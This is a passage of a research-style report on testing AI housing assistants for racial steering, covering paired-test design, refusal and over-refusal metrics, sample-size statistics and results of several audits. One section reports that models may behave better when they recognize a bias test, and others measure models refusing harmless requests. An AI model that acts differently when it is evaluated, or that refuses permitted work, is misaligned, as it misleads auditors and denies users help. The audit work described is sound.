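| Hispanic | 12.5% fewer | 7.5% fewer | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Asian | 9.8% fewer | 6.6% fewer | 15.5% fewer | 18.8% fewer |

Many of the differences within individual pairs are due to chance. For example, an apartment may go to someone else between the two visits. To measure how often agents favored white testers, Turner and colleagues therefore subtracted the share of tests in which the minority tester did better from the share in which the white tester did better. If white testers did better in 30 of 100 tests and minority testers in 20, this *net measure* is 10 percent. It is a conservative estimate, because some of the subtracted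 tests may reflect real favoritism toward minority testers.

Newsday's *Long Island Divided* (2019) was a smaller investigation of real estate agents in the New York suburbs. The newspaper sent out 25 testers with hidden cameras and completed 86 paired tests. It counted a test as unequal treatment only if two fair housing experts, judging separately, both saw evidence of a violation. They did in 40 percent of the tests. The rate was 49 percent in the 39 tests with a Black tester, 39 percent in the 31 with a Hispanic tester, and 19 percent in the 16 with an Asian tester. In 24 percent of all the tests, agents sent the two testers to areas different enough to suggest steering.

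Nineteen percent of 16 tests is only three, so the true rate for Asian buyers could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 46 percent. The newspaper also tested each agent only once, which is too little to show how that agent usually behaves. New York's Department of State later penalized 15 of the 36 agents the paper had named, according to Newsday.

Anyone testing an assistant should compare what it writes about each place as well as which places it names. One real estate agent gave her Black and white testers similar listings in similar areas, so comparing the listings alone would not have shown a difference in treatment. But she told only the white tester to follow the school bus and look at the mothers on the corners, and explained, "I have to say it without saying it." The experts concluded that she was using coded language.

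### Writing the test requests

Samad and colleagues adapted paired testing to language models. They gave each model every combination of four identities (Black, Hispanic, white and unstated), four cities and nine versions of the request, 20 times each. A test for coded requests needs more kinds of variation, because it must also include requests the assistant should not carry out.

A team could start with a few hundred requests modeled on real ones, some harmless, some ambiguous and some discriminatory. Before testing, it should write down which answers it will accept for each, so that nobody adjusts the standard to suit the results. It can then change one thing at a time.

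| What changes | One version | The other version | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | "A home near a mosque" | "A home away from any mosque" | A full answer to the first, and no list chosen to avoid Muslims for the second |
| Group | "Away from any mosque" | "Away from any church" | The same treatment of both |
| User's identity | A Black user wants a walkable suburb | A white user wants a walkable suburb | Suburbs chosen in the same way |
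| Sender | A renter wants "no kids upstairs" | A landlord wants "no kids upstairs" | Help with noise for the renter, and no help excluding families for the landlord |
| Earlier messages | The user rejected a suburb over the commute | The user rejected it over "those people" | New suggestions that ignore who lives there |
| Language | English | Spanish | Equally useful answers |
| City | A Houston landlord asks about refusing vouchers | A New York landlord asks the same | Different answers, each correct under local law |
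| Operator's instructions | "Answer renters' questions" | "Never turn a customer away" | No discriminatory help under either |

Swapping the group in a request can reveal whether an assistant protects some religions more than others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model tested refused most often when the targeted group was Jews or Muslims, and much less often for Christians, atheists and Taoists. A housing assistant with the same bias might help a user avoid living near churches but refuse the same request about mosques.

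Testers can state the user's identity, as Samad and colleagues did, or sign the request with a name that suggests it. Names are more realistic, but the model may not infer the identity from them. HUD's researchers checked for this by having coders guess each tester's race from a name, a voice recording and sometimes a photograph. Agents treated minority testers worse when the testers' race was easy to identify. To run a similar check on a model, testers can ask it in a separate conversation what it would guess about a person with each name.

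Names also suggest social class, and a single name may have odd associations of its own. Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, tested how models choose New York apartments for different renters, and rotated names from published lists so that no single name could determine the result.

Some facts about a user should change the answer, so testers have to judge whether a different answer is also a worse one. Lo had some renters mention a housing voucher, which may limit the rent they can pay. An assistant helps these renters by suggesting apartments the voucher will cover. It serves them worse if it suggests apartments that cost more and are farther from work than others it could have chosen.

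A tester can check the use of earlier messages more thoroughly by making a request explicit gradually. The user asks for a safe area near work, rejects the first suggestion, says something vague about the neighbors, and finally says which neighbors they mean. The tester notes whether the assistant ever starts choosing places by who lives there. In a matching conversation, the user complains about traffic and then parking, which shows whether the assistant becomes suspicious of anyone who is hard to please.

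Native speakers should write the test requests for other languages, because a code such as the French "BBR" loses its meaning in translation. A model may also infer from a request in Spanish that the user is Hispanic. If the Spanish answers are worse, testers can send the English request with a statement that the user is Hispanic. If those answers are also worse, the model's language skills do not fully explain the difference.

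Testing in several cities matters even where the law is the same. Samad and colleagues concluded that "the city is not a neutral testing unit", because a model that steers users in one city may not do so in another.

Testers can write operator instructions that go further than "never turn a customer away", such as "give priority to applicants who fit our community". Researchers have tested rental agents in a similar way, by posing as prejudiced landlords.

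### Tests that look like tests

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models job applications, loan files and emergency cases that differed only in the person's name. When four identical applications appeared side by side under different names, the models always ranked them equal. When asked afterward what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. When the applications also differed in quality, they gave that explanation only 2 percent of the time.

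The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a racial preference. However, a test that always ends in a tie cannot detect such a preference. Housing testers can avoid this problem by sending each version in a separate conversation and varying harmless details, such as the budget or the number of bedrooms.

Every identity must still be paired with every variation equally often. In one part of the hiring test, Black applicants appeared to score lower, but the gap nearly vanished when Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications under different names. The models also favored whichever candidate came first by about as much as they favored any racial group, so a test in which a landlord's assistant ranks applicants should shuffle their order.

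Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial gaps to some rankings to test whether their analysis would detect them. The analysis measured a gap of 0.5 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.1 from no gap. A housing team can do the same by including some answers it knows are discriminatory among those to be graded.

### What local and legal experts add

*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail. In automated red-teaming, one model writes many requests and another grades the answers. This can find phrasings that no person thought of, and it costs little. Lo made 9,945 model calls for $57, whereas Newsday's investigation took three years.

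A model cannot test for a code it has not encountered. A former dispatcher in Chicago could have supplied the code word "guapos" at once. A local agent may know that people in one town say "north of the tracks" when they mean white, and may also notice when an assistant writes it. Samad and colleagues also argue that housing needs local and specialist knowledge.

Lawyers are most useful for deciding what counts as a failure. A grading model trained only on federal law would pass an advertisement that refuses housing vouchers in New York City, while one that is too strict would fail an assistant for telling a buyer the burglary rate. Newsday's rule that two experts must independently agree is worth copying, although it may miss violations that only one of them recognizes.

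A sensible approach is to have experts write the original requests and grading standards, and have models produce the variations. Experts can then grade every answer the grading models disagree on, plus a random sample of the rest in case the models all make the same mistake.

### What to measure

The test should produce at least four results:

- Compliance is the share of discriminatory requests that the assistant carries out, in whole or in part.
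- Over-refusal is the share of legitimate requests that it declines.
- Information withheld is the share of facts a full answer should contain, such as burglary rates or the distance to a mosque, that it leaves out.
- The difference between identities is how much any of these results, or the places suggested, change when only the user's identity changes.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they answered harmful ones unsafely. On one set of prompts, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26 percent of the harmless ones but answered 29.71 percent of the harmful ones unsafely. Airavata, a model for Indian users, did badly on both measures, at 40.70 and 11.70 percent respectively. Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1 percent on each,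 which shows that a model can largely avoid both failures.

Testers should also report refusals separately for each group. Many bias audits discard refusals before scoring, which can hide unequal treatment. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about situations such as renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a mental health condition. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans.

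When Kashif and colleagues ran these refusals through seven bias-scoring tools, none detected the gap. Each tool scored one answer at a time, and a polite refusal looks harmless on its own. The gap appears only when someone compares how many refusals each group received. Kashif and colleagues also recommend a separate category for answers that open with a disclaimer and then help. Housing testers could use this category for an assistant that lectures only Muslim users on fair housing before answering.

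Searching for stock phrases is a poor way to count refusals. Kashif and colleagues' first search missed 20 refusals because the model used a curly apostrophe in "can't". Withheld information is even harder to count this way. Lo looked for refusals and fair housing warnings in the first 600 characters of each answer and found none, but an assistant can leave out crime figures without giving a warning. Checking each answer against a list of the facts it should contain would catch such omissions.

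Grading models are better than phrase searches, but they also make mistakes. Al Hasan and Biswas used two grading models and found that the models agreed well on over-refusal but much less on whether an answer was harmful. For coded requests, human graders should therefore spend most of their time checking compliance.

### Current over-refusal benchmarks

Over-refusal benchmarks are collections of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Jordan ran six commercial models on several of these benchmarks in August 2026 (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). The table gives the share of prompts each model refused, counting only refusals that two grading models both identified.

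| Model | XSTest (250 prompts) | OR-Bench-Hard (1,319) | FalseReject (1,187) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

XSTest, from 2023, is now too easy to be much use, since no model refused more than seven of its prompts. The other two still show differences between the models. But these figures cover only refusals that the models wrote themselves. Anthropic's filter blocked another 17.4 percent of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Opus 5, so users would have received no answer to about 24 percent of those prompts.

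Phrase searches would have overstated GPT-5 mini's refusal rate and understated Opus 5's. Across all of Jordan's prompts, including the harmful ones, a phrase search found that GPT-5 mini refused 32.8 percent of the time, while the grading models found 20.9 percent. The search rate was higher because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal and then answers. For Opus 5, the search found 7.0 percent and the grading models found 11.5 percent.

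None of these benchmarks was written for housing, and a model can be much more cautious in one field than in another. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports tests of 72 models on harmless instructions for a robot that looks after patients. The models refused 11.9 percent of them on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5 percent.

A housing benchmark should include many harmless requests that mention protected traits, such as requests for a home within walking distance of a synagogue, a step-free entrance or a suburb with a Spanish-speaking pediatrician. Assistants are most likely to refuse these by mistake. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32 percent of harmless prompts about Jewish people, and its predecessor refused to answer a user who had only said they were proud to be Jewish. Each harmless request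 also needs a discriminatory counterpart, or an assistant could get a perfect score by never refusing anything.

### How many conversations are enough?

Testers need to repeat requests without changing anything, to learn how much an assistant's answers vary by chance. Suppose an assistant suggests five suburbs, and two of them change when a tester repeats the same request. If two also change when the tester adds that the user is Black, that one comparison is not evidence of steering.

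Lo decided in advance not to report a bias if answers varied more between repeats than between identities, however unlikely the result was to be chance. This rule reduces false alarms but can miss a real effect. Testers can detect a small difference that always favors the same group by averaging enough conversations, and such a difference may matter in a product with millions of users.

The number of conversations depends on the size of the difference that testers want to find. Suppose an assistant refuses 5 percent of harmless requests from Christian users and 10 percent from Muslim users. Testers usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80 percent *power*. The number of conversations needed for each group is then

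*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the desired power. Smaller differences need far more data. Distinguishing 5 percent from 6 percent takes about 8,200 conversations per group.

This formula assumes 430 separate requests. Sending 43 requests ten times each also produces 430 conversations, but the repeats add less information because an assistant that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. If the correlation between repeats were 0.5, the 430 conversations would provide only about as much information as 78 independent ones. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out the extreme case, in which a model always gives the same answer and repeating a request adds no information. Testers should average the repeats of each request before comparing groups.

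Jordan's data suggest that writing more requests improves a test's precision more than repeating the same ones. In one measurement on Opus 5, asking 60 questions once each gave a margin of error of 12.9 percentage points. Asking ten questions ten times each gave 19.4 points, even though it took 100 conversations instead of 60. For more complex designs, *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) cites advice from the American standards agency NIST to use statistical models that account for repeated questions, and to choose the sample size by simulating the whole test.

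Pairing the requests can make a test more sensitive. Suppose testers send each of 430 requests twice, once from a Muslim user and once from a Christian user. The assistant refuses both versions of 13 requests, only the Muslim user's version of 30, and only the Christian user's version of 9. McNemar's test, which *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) suggests for yes-or-no results, uses only the 39 requests with different outcomes. If the user's religion made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 9 would occur in about one in a thousand tests.

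A large test suite will also produce some differences by chance. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about two of those would look significant on average even if the models treated everyone alike. To account for this, they used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the results by *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 ÷ 36, or about 0.0014, the next with twice that, and so on. Every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold counts as a finding, but none of the 36 did.

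A test that finds no difference does not prove equal treatment. Lo estimates that the New York test would very likely have detected a gap of more than about $350 a month between the rents suggested to different groups, but not one of $50. A test report should state the smallest gap the test was likely to detect next to any claim that an assistant showed no bias.

### Testing the model or the finished product

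Testers can send requests directly to a model from their own software through its *API*, or they can use the finished product as a customer would. Lo chose the API so that every renter would get the same fixed list of apartments. If a finished app omits a cheap apartment, an outsider cannot tell whether the model left it out or the search system failed to return it. The listings may also change by the next day, so testers may be unable to repeat the test exactly.

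But results from an API may not hold for the chatbot product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the chatbot interface between March and May 2026. Across nine benchmarks, including one on social bias, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and the answers were more consistent. Neither adding the chatbots' publicly circulated instructions to the API requests nor changing the settings reliably closed the gap.

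The gap between results for the model and results for the finished product could be larger for a housing app, because its operator adds more to the model. A test of OpenAI's model alone would not show which violations Zillow's classifier stops or which harmless requests it blocks. An operator should test through the API to find out why something goes wrong, and test the finished product to find out what customers get. The operator can also record whether the model or a filter refused a request, which outside testers usually cannot see.

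To make product tests fair, Wang and colleagues used new accounts, opened a fresh browser session for each run, turned off memory and submitted matching prompts within seconds of each other. Paired housing tests should copy most of this, especially the timing, since a home may sell between two searches. But *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) notes that memories from earlier chats can change a chatbot's answers, and real users often leave memory on. Testers should run some pairs with memory on, using one account whose user mentioned being Black in a chat about hair care weeks earlier and another whose user mentioned being white.

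The design of a test also depends on who runs it. Turner and colleagues distinguish research testing, which samples a whole market, from enforcement testing, which gathers evidence against one provider. A regulator that wants to know how common steering is should test many assistants in many cities. A fair housing group that suspects one landlord's chatbot should test it repeatedly and keep complete transcripts of every test, including those in which the chatbot did nothing wrong.

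## Do assistants steer people who ask neutral questions?

Older assistants often steered home seekers when they had information about the person's race and could suggest any neighborhood. The evidence on newer models is more reassuring but much scarcer. In a 2026 audit, changing the name on a request or mentioning a housing voucher made almost no difference, but the models were choosing apartments from a fixed list in one city. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the older, open-ended tests on current models.

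In these audits, a difference between users is evidence of steering but does not settle whether an assistant broke the law.

### What GPT-4 suggested

The first large audit, *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (Liu, So and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It tested GPT-4 with 168,000 prompts about renting and buying homes in the ten largest American cities where minorities form the majority. The prompts varied the user's race, gender, sexuality, family status and source of income.

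The team first tried the idea on a smaller scale, with 1,152 prompts about New York, Chicago and San Antonio. The Star's *AI can perpetuate racist bias in real estate, study finds* (2024) quotes one that began "I'm a Black woman with a family moving to New York City" and asked where to buy. GPT-4 tended to suggest poorer, mostly Black neighborhoods to Black users and richer, mostly white ones to white users.

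The full audit also found racial steering and what Liu and colleagues call "default whiteness". When a user mentioned no race, GPT-4's suggestions most resembled those it gave white users. A Black user who mentioned her race in passing could therefore get a different list than if she had not mentioned it.

GPT-4 also directed minority home seekers to neighborhoods that scored lower on an "opportunity index". The index adds up seven census measures, each expressed as the number of standard deviations a neighborhood is from the average. High incomes, rents and home ownership raise the score, while poverty, unemployment, public assistance and single motherhood lower it.

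High rents raise a neighborhood's score on this index, so a cheap neighborhood may be better for someone with little money than its score indicates. GPT-4 often sent voucher holders to low-scoring areas, and some of them would have needed the lower rent. Affordability is a weak justification for the racial gap, however, because the model cannot tell a user's budget from her race.

### Seven models in four cities

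Samad and colleagues extended the test to Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Grok 2. According to a National Fair Housing Alliance poster (2025), the team was still generating answers from these seven models, so the data are probably about a year old. The models are older, and their developers have since released several newer generations.

Each prompt told the model to act as a real estate agent and suggest five ZIP codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York to a buyer from out of state. The prompt called the buyer Black, Hispanic or white, or gave no race. It came in three forms:

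- The *baseline* prompt gave only the city and the buyer's race, if any.
- The *preference* prompt added one of four descriptions of what the buyers wanted.
- The *inferred-priorities* prompt added the same descriptions, then told the model to infer two to four likely priorities and choose places by them.

One description asked for a family house with a garage and a yard, and another asked for a single-level house within budget and no more than a 30-minute drive from downtown. In the two vaguer descriptions, a family with small children wanted a quiet area with good schools, parks and "a strong sense of safety and community", and other buyers wanted lively, walkable streets near restaurants and nightlife.

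With 20 answers to every combination, this produced 2,880 answers per model and 20,160 in all.

#### Measuring the pattern

For each group of buyers, the researchers counted how often a model suggested each ZIP code. They then compared those counts with the share of residents of each race, using Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the ZIP codes twice, once by each measure, and checks how well the two rankings match. If there are no ties, the formula is

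ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² ÷ [ *n*(*n*² − 1) ]

where *n* is the number of ZIP codes and *d* is the difference between a ZIP code's two ranks.

Suppose a model suggests five ZIP codes to Black buyers. Ranked by their share of Black residents, they are A, B, C, D and E. Ranked by how often the model suggests them, they are B, A, C, E and D. Four of the ZIP codes differ by one place between the rankings, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 0.8. A value near 1 means that the model more often suggests ZIP codes with a larger share of Black residents, and a value near −1 means the opposite.

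The table counts the statistically significant correlations that Samad and colleagues report between the suggestions for each group of buyers and the share of residents from that group. "Toward" means that a model favored ZIP codes with more residents of the buyer's own group, and "away" means that it favored ZIP codes with fewer. With seven models and four cities, the highest possible count in each cell is 28.

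| Buyer | Baseline | With preferences | With inferred priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6 toward, 0 away | 6 toward, 2 away | 5 toward, 0 away |
| Hispanic | 5 toward, 1 away | 1 toward, 5 away | 1 toward, 4 away |
| White | 6 toward, 0 away | 10 toward, 1 away | 10 toward, 0 away |
| Total | 17 toward, 1 away | 17 toward, 8 away | 16 toward, 4 away |

Adding preferences raised the number of significant results from 18 to 25, and Samad and colleagues conclude that context often makes more models steer. But the effect seems to vary by buyer group and city. More models sent white buyers to white areas, the number that sent Black buyers to Black areas stayed the same, and the pattern for Hispanic buyers mostly reversed. In Los Angeles, the number of significant results fell from seven to four.

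Part of the overall increase may come from the larger number of answers. The preference results appear to pool all four descriptions, which gives 80 answers for each group in each city, compared with 20 at baseline. More answers usually contain more ZIP codes, and with more ZIP codes a weaker correlation can be significant. The threshold is about 0.63 with ten ZIP codes but only about 0.28 with 50. GPT-4o's preference for white areas for white buyers in New York had a correlation of 0.28, which would not have been significant in a short list of ZIP codes.

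The strongest correlation in the study is 0.90, for Mistral and Black buyers in Los Angeles, but its *p*-value implies that it rests on only about eight ZIP codes.

Some of the 63 significant results are also due to chance. The study calculated up to 252 correlations, and about 13 would look significant even if no model had any racial pattern. About 23 would remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the whole set. In seven of those, a model favored ZIP codes with more Black residents for Black buyers in New York, Chicago or Los Angeles. The evidence that some of these models steered buyers is therefore fairly strong, though many of the individual results are weak.

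#### Houston

Houston was the exception. At baseline, Claude favored ZIP codes with more Black residents for Black buyers, with a correlation of 0.55. When the prompt included preferences, no model showed this pattern, and Llama and Grok favored ZIP codes with fewer Black residents. Three models also directed Hispanic buyers away from Hispanic areas.

When the models had to infer buyers' priorities, some sent Black, Hispanic and white buyers alike toward the whiter parts of Houston. This may not be steering under Judge Posner's reasoning, but it was not necessarily an improvement, because residents of Houston's Black neighborhoods would lose potential buyers of every race.

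Houston also shows a weakness in the measure. Each correlation covers only the suggestions made to one group, without comparing them to another group's. A model that sent everyone to white areas would show a strong correlation for white buyers without treating anyone differently. Comparing the suggestions made to Black and white buyers with the same preferences would measure steering better.

Samad and colleagues suggest that rapid gentrification may have weakened the link between race and place in Houston. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and four cities are too few to show which features of a city matter.

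### How "community" can mean different places

The clearest example of a model answering the same request differently depending on the buyer's race comes from Chicago. When the family wanted good schools, parks, safety and community, GPT-4o and Claude sent Black buyers to mostly Black ZIP codes on the South Side, many with low opportunity scores. They sent white and Hispanic buyers, and those whose race the prompt left out, mainly to the North Side, where scores were generally higher.

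By contrast, the buyers who cared about their budget and a 30-minute drive got little sign of steering outside Houston.

A likely explanation is that a language model generates each word of its answer based on everything in the prompt, including words that ought to be irrelevant. If its training text often mentions Black families and community together with South Side neighborhoods, the word "Black" makes those neighborhoods' ZIP codes more likely to appear in the answer. "Good schools" may point to the North Side when the prompt gives no race, but saying that the buyer is Black can outweigh that association. Race has less effect when the prompt limits driving time, because the same ZIP codes are within 30 minutes of downtown for everyone.

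Samad and colleagues call this room for judgment the model's "interpretive license". Their audit recorded the models' choices but did not examine the internal calculations behind them. They also asked each model for key terms to justify its choices, but left most of the analysis of those terms for later. If a model justified choosing the South Side with "culture" and the North Side with "schools", that would be more direct evidence that it had interpreted the family's wishes based on race.

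A more charitable explanation is that people seldom mention their race to a real estate agent without a reason, so a model might infer from "a Black homebuyer" that the buyer wants Black neighbors. Some Black buyers do, but these buyers had listed what they wanted, and the list did not include Black neighbors. An agent who made the same guess would be choosing homes by race, even with good intentions.

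If that explanation is right, a model might steer less when race comes up incidentally, such as in an old conversation about hair care. An assistant could check its guess by asking what the family means by "community". It could also give every family the same list of areas with good schools and parks.

### Asking the model to infer priorities

Samad and colleagues included the inferred-priorities prompt as a possible remedy that users could apply themselves. They thought that a model that first wrote down the buyers' priorities might use those to choose places and rely less on race.

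It helped in some cases. For Black buyers, Claude's correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.45 in Chicago and from 0.42 to 0.36 in Los Angeles, compared with the prompt that only described their preferences, but it rose from 0.38 to 0.45 in New York. For white buyers, Claude's correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.68 in Houston, while Grok's fell from 0.68 to 0.61 in New York. Gemini's pattern of sending Hispanic buyers to Hispanic areas of Chicago disappeared.

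Across all the models, the number of significant correlations toward the buyer's own group fell only from 17 to 16, while the number away from it fell from eight to four.

The prompt may have done so little because it kept the buyer's race in the request and told the model to infer priorities from its "career experience" as an agent. A model with stereotypes about what Black families want could include them in the list of priorities and then choose places based on that list. Neither this audit nor the later one tried the more obvious remedies of telling the model to disregard race when choosing places or removing race from the request before it reaches the model.

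### Newer models and a fixed list

Lo tested GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on a narrower task in September 2026. Lo invented 150 renters, each with a maximum rent, a number of bedrooms and a longest acceptable commute. For each renter, the model had to pick five of 120 real New York listings. Of these, 40 met all the requirements and the other 80 each failed one, for example by being slightly too expensive.

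Each request came in four versions. One was unsigned, one ended with a name that Americans tend to associate with white people, and one ended with a name they tend to associate with Black people. The fourth mentioned a city housing voucher. All four versions had the same listings in the same order. Each listing showed the address, borough, ZIP code, rent, number of bedrooms and commute, so a model had enough information to sort renters by neighborhood.

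Luna handled all 150 renters, and the two more expensive models handled 60 each. These tests took 6,840 of the audit's 9,945 calls. The audit used the rest to test how well the models rank apartments in general.

#### Almost no differences

Lo planned 48 comparisons between the unsigned requests and the other versions, 36 with Luna and 12 with Claude Opus 5. They covered rent, commuting time, broken requirements and better apartments the model overlooked. After correction for multiple testing, 47 showed no significant difference.

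When Luna received only the request and the list, a white-sounding name raised the typical suggested rent by about $5 a month, a Black-sounding name raised it by about $8, and a voucher lowered it by about $17. All three differences were well within the range of chance.

The one exception was that Claude Opus 5 suggested apartments about $28 a month cheaper to renters with vouchers, which probably helped them. Lo did not count this difference as a finding because of the audit's rule about variation between repeats.

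Another 105 comparisons covered the neighborhoods of the suggested apartments, including residents' incomes and race, and none was significant after correction. In Luna's answers, the typical suggested neighborhood was 4.2 percent Black for unsigned requests and 4.7 percent Black for both groups of names. The result closest to steering again came from Claude Opus 5's suggestions for voucher holders, which were in areas where the nonwhite share of residents was about 2 percentage points higher. This may be a side effect of the lower rents, since cheaper apartments tend to be in poorer areas.

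In a separate test, Lo changed one sentence so that the renter cared most about rent instead of commuting time, and the typical suggested rent fell by $646 a month. Luna's suggestions therefore depended heavily on what renters said they wanted, even though the names they signed had little effect.

The models served all renters about equally poorly. For 39 percent of Luna's suggestions, the same list contained another apartment that was at least as good on rent, commute and bedrooms and better on at least one of them. The better apartment was typically $900 a month cheaper. Telling Luna to check every listing against every requirement did not change the figure. Using ordinary software to remove unsuitable listings beforehand lowered it to 35 percent.

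#### What the test could miss

Lo found no refusals or fair housing warnings, but the listings contained no crime or school figures for the models to withhold, and the prompt limited the explanation of each choice to fewer than 12 words.

The listings also came from an expensive part of the market. In the typical suggested neighborhood, the median household income was about $158,000 and 38 percent of residents were nonwhite, compared with about $82,000 and 76 percent in the typical New York neighborhood. A model that steered Black renters to Black neighborhoods would have had fewer such neighborhoods to choose from than a real renter would.

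People with the white-sounding names in this test tend to have better-educated mothers than people with the Black-sounding names, so the names suggest class as well as race. Lo points out that prejudice about either should push the results in the same direction, making a difference easier to find. That defense is fair if the models inferred anything from the names in the signatures, but the audit did not check whether they did.

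### Why the audits can all be right

The audits differ in so many ways that their results do not contradict each other.

| | Liu and colleagues | Samad and colleagues | Lo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Suggest neighborhoods | Suggest five ZIP codes | Pick five apartments from a list |
| Race | Stated | Stated | Suggested by a name |
| Wishes | A place to rent or buy | None, plain or subjective | Rent, bedrooms, commute and a stated priority |
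| Models | GPT-4 | Seven models from early 2025 or before | GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 |
| Places | Ten cities | Four cities | New York |

The most obvious difference is whether the model chooses where to look. A model that suggests neighborhoods from memory relies on what its training text associates with them, and it can leave out half a city before the user sees any listings. A model that picks from 120 listings can use their rents and commuting times. Lo thinks steering may happen when a model decides where to look and disappear when it only ranks what it has been given, but says the audit did not test this.

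Stating a buyer's race also gives a model a stronger cue than a signature does. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six ways of telling a model who the user is and found that very explicit ones produced more bias than subtler ones. It adds that these explicit statements may be unnatural. According to *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), changing the cue for the same group can change both the size and direction of the measured bias. A result for names therefore cannot be assumed to hold for stated race, or vice versa.

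The requests also differed, which has received less attention. Lo's renters asked for things a model can look up, much like the buyers with a budget and a 30-minute drive. Even the older models seldom steered those buyers, except in Houston. None of Lo's renters asked for safety or community. Some said the neighborhood mattered most to them, which left the model a little room for judgment, but far less than the Chicago family's request did.

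Newer models may do better because developers have had time to read the earlier audits and train against the behavior they describe. But a model can learn not to react to names on a list of apartments and still associate Black families with particular districts, so better results on one task are weak evidence about the other.

Samad and colleagues also used a looser statistical standard than Lo. They report every correlation that is significant at the usual 5 percent level, while Lo corrected for multiple testing. A stricter standard would leave fewer significant correlations in the earlier audit, but some would remain.

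Of these explanations, the kind of task and the kind of wish seem most likely to matter, because the older models already steered less when the request was concrete. The published data cannot rule out that the age of the models accounts for much of the gap.

### The experiment that would separate the explanations

Lo proposes testing the same renters and identity cues in three ways. The model would pick from a fixed list, pick from listings from its own search, or suggest neighborhoods without a list. If differences appeared only when the model chose where to look, that freedom would be the cause.

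Testers would learn little from that experiment if the models ignored names in all three settings, so they should also state the user's race in some requests. They should give half the users a plain wish, such as a short commute, and the other half a vague one, such as "a safe area with a sense of community". They could use five versions of the user: one with no identity, a Black and a white user who state their race, and a Black and a white user who only sign a name. With three tasks, two kinds of wish, 150 requests and three repeats, each model would need 13,500 calls. At the average prices in Lo's audit, that would cost about $14 for Luna and $600 for Claude Opus 5.

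The testers should give older models the same requests to find out whether newer ones have improved. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3 are good candidates because anyone can still download the versions their developers released.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) already provides part of the design. It adapted the GPT-4 audit by telling models that the user was Black or white and giving them a fixed list of neighborhoods in each of the same ten cities. The user's race is still stated explicitly, but the models can no longer suggest places outside the list. Running this version and an open-ended one on the same models would show how much the list matters.

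If the results show that current models steer only when they choose which neighborhoods to suggest, operators could have ordinary software select areas by price and commute, then let the model compare them. If models also steer when ranking a fixed list of neighborhoods, that safeguard would not be enough. If they do neither, even when users state their race and ask for "community", newer models have probably improved.

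Until someone runs that test, Lo's result is most relevant to an assistant that ranks listings a search has already returned. It is much less relevant to the couple who asked ChatGPT to choose a town in Pennsylvania. A Zillow search inside ChatGPT can involve both tasks, because the model may choose three suburbs before it searches for listings and then rank only homes in those suburbs.

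## Should the assistant refuse, rewrite or flag the request?

An assistant should answer most ambiguous requests with the same sourced facts it would give anyone, without refusing, rewriting or flagging them. When a request plainly asks for help excluding a protected class, the assistant should say which part it won't do and help with the rest. This combines a partial refusal with a rewrite that the user is told about. Flagging a request to a human reviewer is the riskiest response for innocent users, and is easiest to justify when a landlord or employer repeatedly tries to exclude people.

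### What developers tell their models

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. It released the current version on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version is based on five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care.

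According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms. On a natural reading, these people include residents and rejected applicants who never join the conversation, and the norms would include the Realtors' advice to give every client the same kind of neighborhood information.

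These values don't settle the hard cases. In his blog review *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the earlier edition is probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's thinking.

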